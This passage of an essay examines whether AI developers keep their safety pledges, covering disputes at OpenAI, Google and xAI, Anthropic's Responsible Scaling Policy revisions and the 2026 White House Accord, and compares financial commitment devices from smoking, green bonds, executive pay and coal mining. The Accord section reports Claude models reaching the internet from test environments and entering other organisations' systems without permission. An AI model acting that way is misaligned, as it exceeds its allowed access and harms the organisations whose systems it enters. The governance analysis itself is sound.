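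OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own over long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI's reading would make the promise very hard to enforce, because the company says it has no robust way to measure such autonomy. Even if the reading was honest, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and profited from the interpretation. No independent body could rule on the dispute before the model went on sale.

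Google's case depends on facts that only Google has. On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. In a second reply, Google said that it had also done additional evaluations and that they showed the launch was safe.

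Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, so that people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. This is plausible, but it is an inference. If Google ran thorough additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate without publishing the results. If it relied on the earlier evaluations, it was stretching the meaning of "material increase", since the score had more than doubled.

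OpenAI's best-known promise about resources is even harder to check. In July 2023 it said that over the next four years it would give 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share. Altman replied to Leike, saying that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, but he gave no figures.

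A judge would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, how much it later gave the team, and whether safety work elsewhere in the company counted, none of which outsiders knew. The four years also don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still argue that the promise isn't due yet.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic changed its promise openly and explained why. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. According to GovAI's summary of the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what such models would require.

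The changes below come from the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allows six months between full rounds of testing instead of three; replaces fixed tests with a broader argument that a model is far from a danger threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds; drops a promise to define the tests for each level by the time models reach the level below |
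| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause whatever competitors do; adds safety roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
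| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic didn't always follow the early versions exactly. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year and reported four shortfalls. One round of testing had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full capabilities, so they could have underestimated what it could do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and said that the three extra days had produced better tests. If a developer had staked $100 million on meeting such a deadline, a judge bound by the literal wording might have had to make it forfeit the money over that delay, which few people would want.

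In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. That same month, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the relevant dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. That may be right, but if money had been at stake, the counterparty would have objected to Anthropic relaxing the terms just as they took effect.

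Then came the rewrite of February 2026. Besides its fear that careless rivals would set the pace, Anthropic gave a reason that bears directly on any bet: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. (Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, has also described pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities.)

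Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company alone might be unable to provide the highest safeguards. It cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

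Anthropic added three main things to the policy. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It must also bring in outside reviewers if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information readers would need to assess the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

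An appendix still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and it warns that it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and in November 2026 it did announce a six-week release pause.

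Critics and Anthropic disagree about whether all this broke a promise. Gallagher says the company abandoned binding commitments, and recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Gallagher also objects that Anthropic never submitted the stricter policy under California's new law. It wrote a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework instead, so only its vague promises were legally binding. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most severe risks and to meet legal requirements in other documents.

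In response to the broader charge, Anthropic says that it always intended the policy as "a living document" and that it made the change before reaching the higher levels. It had feared having to pause while less careful rivals carried on, but wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic has the better case on the wording, because it had promised to pause under certain conditions and reserved the right to revise the policy, and there is no public proof that the conditions were ever met.

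But Anthropic itself decided whether the conditions were met. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The critics are also right that the original promise was valuable because people who trusted it were counting on Anthropic to pause even when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew the promise when such a pause began to look likely.

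If Anthropic had posted a five-year, $1 billion bond on the original text of its policy in September 2023, it would probably have lost none of that money by February 2026. It could still have rewritten the policy that month, but the bond would have applied to the original wording until 2028. The bond would have done little at the levels that matter most, however, because Anthropic had promised to have ASL-4 safeguards ready in time without defining most of them, and a judge couldn't have ruled on the undefined ones.

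### Promises that developers kept

Developers have kept quite a few promises, including some that took real work. By METR's count, twelve companies kept the promise they made in Seoul to publish a frontier safety framework. Publishing one doesn't take much effort, as xAI showed with a draft that contained placeholders. Eight other signatories hadn't published one by the end of 2025.

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a better test. The policy required them for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated the safeguards in May 2025 even though it wasn't certain its models had crossed the threshold. The company says it developed stronger protections than it would have without the policy, and that OpenAI and Google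 DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Only Anthropic can know whether it would have built the classifiers anyway, but this is still the best example so far of a promise that changed a developer's behaviour with no money at stake.

Anthropic has kept smaller promises too. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to publishing a report on sabotage risks from any future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it did so for Opus 4.6. By April 2026 it had also met two goals from its new roadmap by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

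Developers could keep these promises without sacrificing too much, as the formula predicts for a stake of zero. Anthropic says it could provide the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs", and it dropped the promise to pause because it thought the costs of later levels might not be reasonable. OpenAI and Google would have had to hold back important products if they had accepted their critics' readings of their promises. The sample is small, and critics write more about broken promises than kept ones, so a success rate calculated from these cases would be unreliable. But none of them shows a developer giving up a large commercial advantage because it had promised to.

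### What breaking a promise cost

Outsiders caught xAI easily because it had published both the limit and the score. AI Lab Watch pointed out the breach, and Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* about a month after the release. Drew quoted a critic who called it concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". In the formula, *p* was close to 1. Unless xAI believed that its rule didn't apply, it must have expected the damage to its reputation to be smaller than the cost of delaying or retraining the model.

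xAI appears to have faced no lasting penalty for missing its own target. It never had to withdraw the programming model or pay anyone. A year later, Musk signed a new set of safety commitments at the White House with the heads of other AI companies.

The dispute over computing power hurt OpenAI more, because it lost Leike, one of its most prominent safety researchers, who then criticised it in public. That may be the most serious kind of damage for a company that competes fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Leike had broader complaints about OpenAI's priorities, and might have left even if the team had received its full 20 percent. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the unmet promise contributed to his departure.

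Customers don't seem to have punished developers for breaking safety pledges. Gallagher reported in 2026 that Anthropic was on pace for nearly $20 billion in annual revenue around the time it dropped its promise to pause. Some customers want fewer restrictions, as the complaints about refusals by Anthropic's models showed. A hospital or a bank might prefer a supplier that keeps its safety commitments, but before switching it would have to learn about a breach, care about it, and have a better alternative.

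Valuations can't settle the question either, because a highly valued company might have been worth even more without its disputes over safety. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion. If such disputes had cut that figure by just 0.1 percent, OpenAI would have lost $730 million, more than twice the $300 million that the earlier example assumed for *R*. Nobody could detect such a small effect while investors were bidding up the whole industry. The evidence therefore can't show that *R* is zero, but it suggests that *R* was too small to stop these companies when a product was ready. The fines that state laws now add are small by comparison.

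Relying on reputation also gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises and publish fewer results. If xAI hadn't published its MASK score, no one could have shown that the model failed. Anthropic drew heavy criticism for weakening what Gallagher calls the strongest safety commitment of any frontier AI company, while a developer that had never promised to pause had nothing to withdraw. A financial stake would create the same incentive if the developer lost it only when someone proved a breach. If the developer instead had to prove that it kept the promise to get its money back, it would have a reason to publish.

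### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest large set of promises is meant to fix some of these problems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection in the two-page document. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

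The companies had a pressing reason to mention hacking, because Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents. The accord created no new legal duties, although it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The administration has since tried to sound stricter. Its AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

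Five of the six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, had also signed the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues gave those five an average score of 71 percent, well above the average for all 16 companies. The sixth is SpaceX, which now owns xAI. xAI didn't sign in 2023, so its record consists mainly of the Seoul promises and its MASK limit.

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met with the task force on 3 December. Besides the deadline of 31 December 2026 for internal teams and outside auditors, Stan lists three commitments. Each company must announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. It will also aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance. The controls are supposed to ensure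 that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

None of these deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so it was too early to know whether the companies had complied. The dates are still an improvement on 2023, when the White House asked for no proof and set no schedule. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they had done about each one. According to Mascellino, the accord has auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn that a company has an auditor but not what the auditor found.

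A company might also try to count a review it already pays for as the accord's audit. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires a third party to check roughly once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures. Anthropic specifies that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", whereas the accord calls for an auditor that assesses whether the safety controls work. The commitment to have minimum standards in place by 31 January is even looser, because the standards are internal and a company could meet it with very weak ones.

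## What happened when people and firms staked money on their own targets

AI developers have not staked money on their safety commitments, so the closest evidence comes from people and companies that staked money on other targets. Smokers have deposited savings that they would lose if they kept smoking. Companies have agreed to pay more interest if they miss environmental targets, and many boards tie part of executives' bonuses to such targets. US coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring the land they mine.

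### Smokers who deposited their savings

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a forfeitable bond on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A local bank offered a savings account to 781 smokers it had picked at random from a larger group. Those who accepted opened the account with at least 50 pesos (about $1) and could add money for six months, but they earned no interest and couldn't withdraw anything. Then they took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got all their money back. Otherwise, the bank gave it to charity.

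Only 83 people, or 11 percent, signed up. By the end they had deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about as much as they would have spent on cigarettes in that time. Two-thirds of them failed the test and lost their money.

People who sign up for such an account may be keener to quit than people who don't. To separate that keenness from the effect of the deposit, Giné and colleagues compared everyone who got the offer, including those who refused it, with a control group that got only leaflets about smoking. They gave both groups a surprise test after 12 months, when nobody still had money at stake. The offer raised the share of people who passed by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. In the control group, 9 to 15 percent passed.

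The deposits may not explain all of this improvement. Only 21 of the 83 signers passed the surprise test, and 21 people are 2.7 percent of those who got the offer. Even if none of the 21 would have quit without a deposit, something else must account for the rest. It may be luck, or some smokers may have refused the account but tried to quit after hearing about it. Most account holders also had a visit from a deposit collector every week, which may have helped them. When the bank offered the account without these visits, only 4 percent signed up. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.)

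Smokers who passed the six-month test had deposited 1,080 pesos on average, compared with 277 pesos for those who failed. By the halfway point, only about one in ten of those who later failed was still adding money. This limited their losses, as Giné and colleagues point out, but it also meant that the people who most needed an incentive had the least at stake. A developer allowed to build up its deposit gradually might likewise stop paying in once it began to doubt it would keep its promise, so collecting the whole sum at the start would be safer.

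Smokers are far more willing to accept a reward than to risk their own money. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) enrolled 2,538 employees of the American company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. Some could earn about $800 by quitting. Others had to deposit $150 of their own money, which they would get back along with about $650 if they quit. A control group got only the usual advice and free help, and 6.0 percent of that group stayed off cigarettes for six months.

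| | Reward | Deposit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the offer | 90.0% | 13.7% |
| Quit for six months, among everyone who got the offer | 15.7% | 10.2% |
| Quit for six months, among those who accepted | 17.1% | 52.3% |

The quit rate in the bottom row is three times as high for deposits as for rewards, partly because people who accept a deposit are likelier to quit anyway. Halpern and colleagues estimated that among smokers who would have accepted either offer, a deposit raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than a reward did, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 22.8 points. So a bit more than a third of the 35-point gap in the bottom row came from the deposit changing people's behaviour, and the rest came from differences in who accepted each offer.

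That second part matters to someone deciding whom to believe, though a doctor who wants as many people as possible to quit should discount it. A smoker who had put down $150 was three times as likely to succeed as one who had only accepted a reward, and an outsider could have known this on the day of the deposit. Yet almost half of these depositors failed, as did most depositors in the Philippines.

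The low sign-up rates probably carry over to companies, whose shareholders may object to locking up money for no return. The effect on behaviour is less likely to carry over, because smokers who sign such a contract want to quit and are protecting themselves from their cravings, whereas a developer mostly has to resist pressure from rivals. Companies can also calculate whether a penalty is worth paying, which people seldom do during a craving.

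Both trials also show the limits of testing at a set date. In the Philippines, the bank scheduled the six-month test up to four weeks ahead, and a smoker could pass by abstaining for a few days. In the American trial, about half of those who had quit for six months did not prove at 12 months that they were still abstinent, and by then the deposit programmes no longer did measurably better than the usual help. A developer might likewise be careful around an audit and relax once it got its deposit back.

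### Companies that pay more interest if they miss a target

A company that issues a bond borrows money from investors and pays them yearly interest, called the coupon. With a sustainability-linked bond, the company also sets itself a target, usually environmental, with a deadline. If it misses the target, it agrees to pay a higher coupon until the loan ends, and this increase is called a step-up. An outside verifier typically checks the result. The company can spend the money on whatever it likes.

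The Italian energy group Enel has issued more sustainability-linked bonds than any other company. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) describes one it sold in October 2020. Enel would pay 1 percent interest a year until 2027, rising to 1.25 percent if renewables made up less than 60 percent of its generating capacity by 2022. It reported 63 percent and paid nothing extra.

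Enel then missed its 2023 target for limiting the greenhouse gases its power plants emitted per unit of electricity. The miss raised the coupon by 0.25 percentage points on ten bonds, about a third of the sustainability-linked bonds Enel had issued, according to the pensions magazine IPE. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* lists €5.75 billion of euro bonds and $4.75 billion of dollar notes. The extra interest was therefore €14.4 million a year on the euro bonds and $11.9 million on the dollar notes. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* puts the total at €25 million a year, or up to about €96 million if all the bonds run to maturity. Enel also owed a smaller penalty on a bank credit line, at most $6.75 million a year, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

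GlobalCapital noted that Enel paid without trying to avoid the penalty. The company had missed the target because the Italian and Spanish governments, fearing energy shortages after Russia invaded Ukraine, made power companies keep burning coal. Most observers therefore didn't blame Enel, and GlobalCapital thought that damage to its reputation would probably have hurt it more than losing the money. If so, one of the largest penalties in this market was smaller than the reputational damage a company like Enel already risks when it makes a promise with no money attached.

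The penalty went to Enel's lenders, who gained from the company's failure much as the sceptic does in a bet. On the day of the announcement, an Enel bond with a step-up rose in price relative to a similar bond without one, because its holders would now earn more. Some companies avoid this by naming another recipient. Almost a quarter of the bonds in a study by the law firm CMS required a payment to a third party, such as a charity, if the company missed its target.

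#### Whether the bonds cut emissions

Berrada and colleagues compared companies that issued these bonds with companies that didn't, before and after the bonds came out. The issuers' carbon intensity fell about 7 percentage points a year faster afterwards. This is a big difference, since the average rate of decline was about 6 percent a year.

It is unclear how much of the drop in carbon intensity the penalties caused. Companies chose whether to issue the bonds, and those that did may already have been planning to close coal plants. Carbon intensity here means emissions divided by revenue, so it also falls when a company raises its prices. In a simpler comparison by Berrada and colleagues, issuers and other companies cut their total emissions by similar percentages.

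The penalties also look too small to have had such a large effect. Extra effort only raises a company's chance of meeting a target like Enel's, so the most it should spend to avoid a penalty is the penalty multiplied by that increase. If extra effort would have raised Enel's chance by 30 percentage points, it would have saved about €29 million in expected interest, which is less than one large wind farm costs. The bonds may have helped in other ways, such as by making managers measure emissions and report them to lenders every year.

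#### Small penalties, late tests and early exits

Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examined 208 bonds issued up to the end of 2021. Among bonds whose only penalty for a missed target was a rise in the interest rate, about 60 percent set that rise at exactly 0.25 percentage points, whatever the company or target. The average rise was 0.31 points, compared with an average interest rate of 2.61 percent.

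Some companies may save money by issuing sustainability-linked bonds even if they miss their targets. Ul Haq and Doumbia cite a study by Kölbel and Lambillon, who matched 102 of these bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. The companies paid 0.29 percentage points less interest on the sustainability-linked bonds, while the average penalty for missing a target was 0.27 points and applied for only part of the bond's life.

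Other researchers dispute that figure. Berrada and colleagues point out that investors may accept a lower coupon partly because they expect to collect the penalty later, so the gap isn't all profit for the company. Lefournier (2023) argues that the two kinds of bond carry the same yield, and that neither companies nor investors have an interest in a large step-up. But Berrada and colleagues also found that 36 percent of the bonds sold for more than they would have been worth if the company had been certain to miss its target and pay the penalty, which means investors in those bonds paid more for the promise than the company could lose by breaking it.

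A company can shrink the penalty further by negotiating a late test date or the right to repay early. Suppose it borrows €1 billion for ten years with a step-up of 0.25 percentage points. A miss costs it €17.5 million in extra interest if the test comes after three years, but only €5 million if the test comes after eight. If the company can also repay the loan at that point, a miss may cost it nothing.

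Ul Haq and Doumbia found signs that companies choose their dates with this in mind. On average, the test came 57 percent of the way through the bond's life when a miss would raise the coupon, but 36 percent of the way through on the few bonds where success would lower it. Bonds with larger penalties tended to have later tests, and heavy emitters were more likely than other companies to set late ones. Forty of the 208 bonds gave the company a right to repay early that could reduce or avoid a penalty, and fewer than half of the step-up bonds among them charged extra for using that right after a miss. The research firm BloombergNEF found a higher share. According to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties*, companies could repay a quarter of all such bonds before any penalty applied.

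The targets were often easy to meet or not central to the company's business. Global Trading's *ESG benefits fall short of investors’ expectations* reported that Sustainable Fitch, which rates these bonds, studied the first 30 issuers and found that only 47 percent had set a target on something central to their business. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a nonprofit, judged that 33 percent, by value, of the bonds issued in one year were in line with climate goals, which was an improvement. InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working* explains that some contracts also excuse a company that misses its target because of a change in law or policy. Such a clause might have spared Enel a penalty it hardly deserved, but a company could also use one as a pretext to avoid paying.

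Investors could have insisted on better terms, but mostly they didn't. Berrada and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aleszczyk and Loumioti, which found that institutional investors generally overpaid for bonds with unambitious goals. Many of these investors presumably wanted bonds with a green label, which a bond could carry even if its target was weak.

#### When the deadlines arrived

More than 250 bonds had targets due in 2025, up from about 24 the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Hundreds of Companies Have to Meet ESG Goals This Year* (2025). Europcar, Legrand, Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor missed theirs. The criticism that companies only set targets they are sure to meet is therefore too strong.

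But the losses seem to have made companies more cautious. IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* predicted that issuers would set "more realistic ambitions" after a series of missed targets. Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition* reported, using World Bank figures, that issuers sold 61 percent less of this debt in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Accusations of greenwashing contributed to the decline, and sales of other green and social bonds also fell that year, though by much less.

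An AI developer could copy much of this arrangement, including the outside verifier and the fixed date, but the penalty would have to be far larger. The careless developer in the earlier example had $2 billion to gain by skipping a test, and only a stake above $3.7 billion would have stopped it. An interest rate increase of 0.25 percentage points over five years comes to 1.25 percent of the sum borrowed, so the developer would have to borrow $296 billion to put that much at stake.

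### Executives whose bonuses depend on targets

Many companies tie part of their executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, a category that includes worker safety. This is a milder stake than a deposit, because executives who miss a target go without a bonus but lose nothing they already own.

For *ESG Overperformance?*, Badawi and Bartlett (2024) read the pay reports that S&P 500 companies published in 2023 and found ESG targets in 315 of them. Where the reports gave results for annual bonuses, executives met or exceeded every ESG target at 76 percent of companies, but every financial target at only 44 percent. They missed all their ESG targets at 2 percent of companies and all their financial targets at 22 percent.

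Little money depended on these results. On average, the ESG part of the annual bonus was about 2.5 percent of a chief executive's pay for the year. Fewer than 50 companies put such targets into their long-term share awards, which make up most of a chief executive's pay, and there the average was 6.8 percent.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a target bonus of $7.5 million in the 2022 financial year, and 10 percent of it depended on culture, diversity and sustainability. The board decided that he had greatly exceeded expectations and paid 165 percent of that part, or about $1.24 million, out of a total package of nearly $55 million. The next year it paid 110 percent. An outsider could hardly say what would have counted as a failure. The board's reasons included, in the first year, that Microsoft's culture had evolved "while staying true to" its values and, in the second, that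 layoffs had been carried out with "a focus on dignity and respect for the impacted employees".

A committee of independent directors formally sets such targets, usually with advice from a pay consultant, but Badawi and Bartlett suspect that executives help make them easy. If executives were meeting hard targets, outside ratings of their companies should have improved. Yet meeting targets had no link to two of the three rating agencies' scores and only a weak link to the third's. Shareholders were also more likely to vote against the pay plans of companies that had met all their ESG targets, a pattern that did not appear for financial targets. Neither result is conclusive, because the ratings may be poor measures and shareholders vote against pay plans for many reasons.

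Executives did miss targets when the number was hard to fudge. Of the 59 companies that missed at least one ESG target, just over half had missed one on worker safety. Companies usually measure this by their rate of recordable injuries, which American employers have to track under federal rules. The energy company EOG Resources met or beat its goals on methane, gas flaring and oil spills in 2022, but missed the one on injuries. (Accidents also depend partly on luck, so a safety target may be harder to hit than an emissions target even if the board was equally lenient about both.)

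Michaely, Schmid and Wang (2024), in *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, similarly found that companies that wrote explicit targets into executives' pay did better on precisely measurable goals, such as emissions. For vaguer goals, such as relations with the local community, looser arrangements worked, sometimes better than explicit targets. An AI developer might therefore tie executives' pay to a numerical target for, say, the time taken to fix a reported security flaw, but leave the board to judge the quality of its risk assessments. The board would have to be willing to withhold pay if they were poor.

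Companies also seem to put more pay at risk where they already have other reasons to improve. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* reports that binding targets with significant weight are most common in energy, utilities and manufacturing, where cutting emissions or waste often saves money or avoids fines. Financial companies tend to list many goals and attach little pay to any of them.

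At the usual percentages, this kind of pay would do little to slow a race between AI developers. Suppose a chief executive owns $500 million of the company's shares and earns $10 million a year, 2.5 percent of which depends on meeting safety targets. Missing every target would cost the executive $250,000. An early release that raised the share price by 0.1 percent would add $500,000 to the value of those shares.

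### Coal companies that guaranteed their own clean-up

American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine, for example by regrading and replanting it. Because a company could go out of business before it has done so, regulators require a financial guarantee. The company can put up collateral such as cash or property, or buy a surety bond, in which another company promises to pay. State and federal agencies reported holding about $10.2 billion in guarantees in 2018, according to Environmental Protection's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018).

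Some of that total was only a promise. The law let states accept a self-bond, in which a company guaranteed the cost on the strength of its own finances. Self-bonding was cheap because the company didn't have to put up collateral or pay anyone else to back the guarantee. Nationally, self-bonds reached $3.86 billion, according to Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy*.

Between August 2015 and April 2016, three of the four largest American coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. They had pledged a total of $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, a report by WORC, a campaign group that wanted to abolish the practice. Peabody alone accounted for nearly $1.4 billion. A bankruptcy judge can decide which creditors get paid and how much, according to HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may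 leave taxpayers paying for clean up*, so the states had to compete with banks and other lenders for the remaining money.

Liquidation would have been the worst case, because it would have turned the self-bonds into what WORC calls an uncollectible "I.O.U." The three companies instead used bankruptcy to cut their debts and keep operating. They still had to restore the land, but the research group Carbon Tracker questioned whether the slimmed-down companies could afford it.

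Insurance Journal (2016) reported that in May 2016 the director of the federal mining regulator advised states to stop taking new self-bonds because the industry was in such poor shape. By then all three companies had filed for bankruptcy. Environmental groups had already warned that western coal states were leaving the system open to abuse. In *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended ending self-bonding. People it interviewed said that the bankruptcies and falling demand for coal had made self-bonds riskier.

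If a developer signed a contract to pay a penalty from its own future funds instead of depositing the money, it would in effect be offering a self-bond.

A surety bond would be safer, though an insurer can also become unable to pay. The energy research institute IEEFA argued that the government should examine the insurers behind reclamation bonds more closely, as well as the mining companies. Coal companies failed within months of each other because demand fell for all of them at once. AI developers depend on the same investors and many of the same suppliers, so an insurer that guaranteed several of them could face claims on all of them at the same time.

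Mining is the easier case in other respects. An inspector can see whether a company has replanted a hillside, and a regulator can estimate what the job will cost and ask for that sum. If the company defaults, the regulator can use the money to pay someone else to do the work. A forfeited deposit from an AI developer could pay for a late test, but it couldn't undo a release if other people had already downloaded the model.

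Coal companies also must give some kind of guarantee. Nobody has to persuade them to volunteer, but the result depends heavily on how strict the regulator is. Regulators could choose whether to accept self-bonds, and some kept accepting them even as the coal industry declined.

### What the cases have in common

Few people or companies volunteer to risk a painful amount of money. About nine in ten smokers refused to make a deposit, even when they could have got back more than five times what they put in. Companies issued sustainability-linked bonds much more readily, but the penalty for missing the target was tiny and the green label may have saved them money. People do bind themselves when they have little to lose. Giné and colleagues mention an experiment in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. An AI developer would therefore probably choose a small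 stake unless a regulator or a large customer insisted on more.

Those who set their own targets also lost less often. Hardly any executives missed all their ESG targets. The bank in the Philippines gave everyone the same nicotine test, and two-thirds of its customers lost their money. Quitting smoking is unusually hard, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, a developer that won every bet on its own safety might have picked easy targets.

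When someone lost, a number usually settled the matter. Enel paid because its emissions were above the limit, even though it had a good excuse. EOG's board recorded a miss because the company's injury rate was too high. Nobody could have used a number to rule against Nadella on whether Microsoft's culture had stayed true to its values. Whether the winner then got paid depended on who was holding the money. The bank already had the smokers' savings when the smokers failed the test, while the coal states had to seek payment alongside other creditors in bankruptcy court.

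The people and firms in these cases faced far less pressure than a leading AI developer does. The smokers risked a few dollars or a few hundred, and Enel risked less than €100 million on bonds worth about €10 billion. These cases are good evidence that deposits can help people who want to keep a promise, and that companies will pay modest penalties when they miss a clear target. They don't show whether a company would give up billions of dollars in sales to get its deposit back.

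## Choosing the milestone and who judges it

Enel's lenders collected extra interest because one emissions figure was over the limit. Few AI safety promises contain such a figure, so a developer that wants to bet on a promise must first turn it into a condition that a judge can rule on. The developer also needs a judge who understands the subject and gains nothing from the ruling.

### Rewriting a promise to test

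A typical promise is "We will test our models for dangerous capabilities before release." If $100 million depended on it, the parties to the bet would argue over the meaning of nearly every word.

The phrase "our models" might or might not include updates, and Google and its critics disagreed about this over Deep Think. A bond could instead cover any model, new or updated, that beats the developer's last tested model by a set margin on a public measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

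A promise to "test" a model can require very little. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 hard software tasks through an API. The model did so well that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities from those tasks alone. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic would still have kept a promise to "test". The bond should therefore name the dangers to be tested for and guarantee the evaluator a minimum period with the model. It shouldn't list individual tests, because they quickly become too easy for new models.

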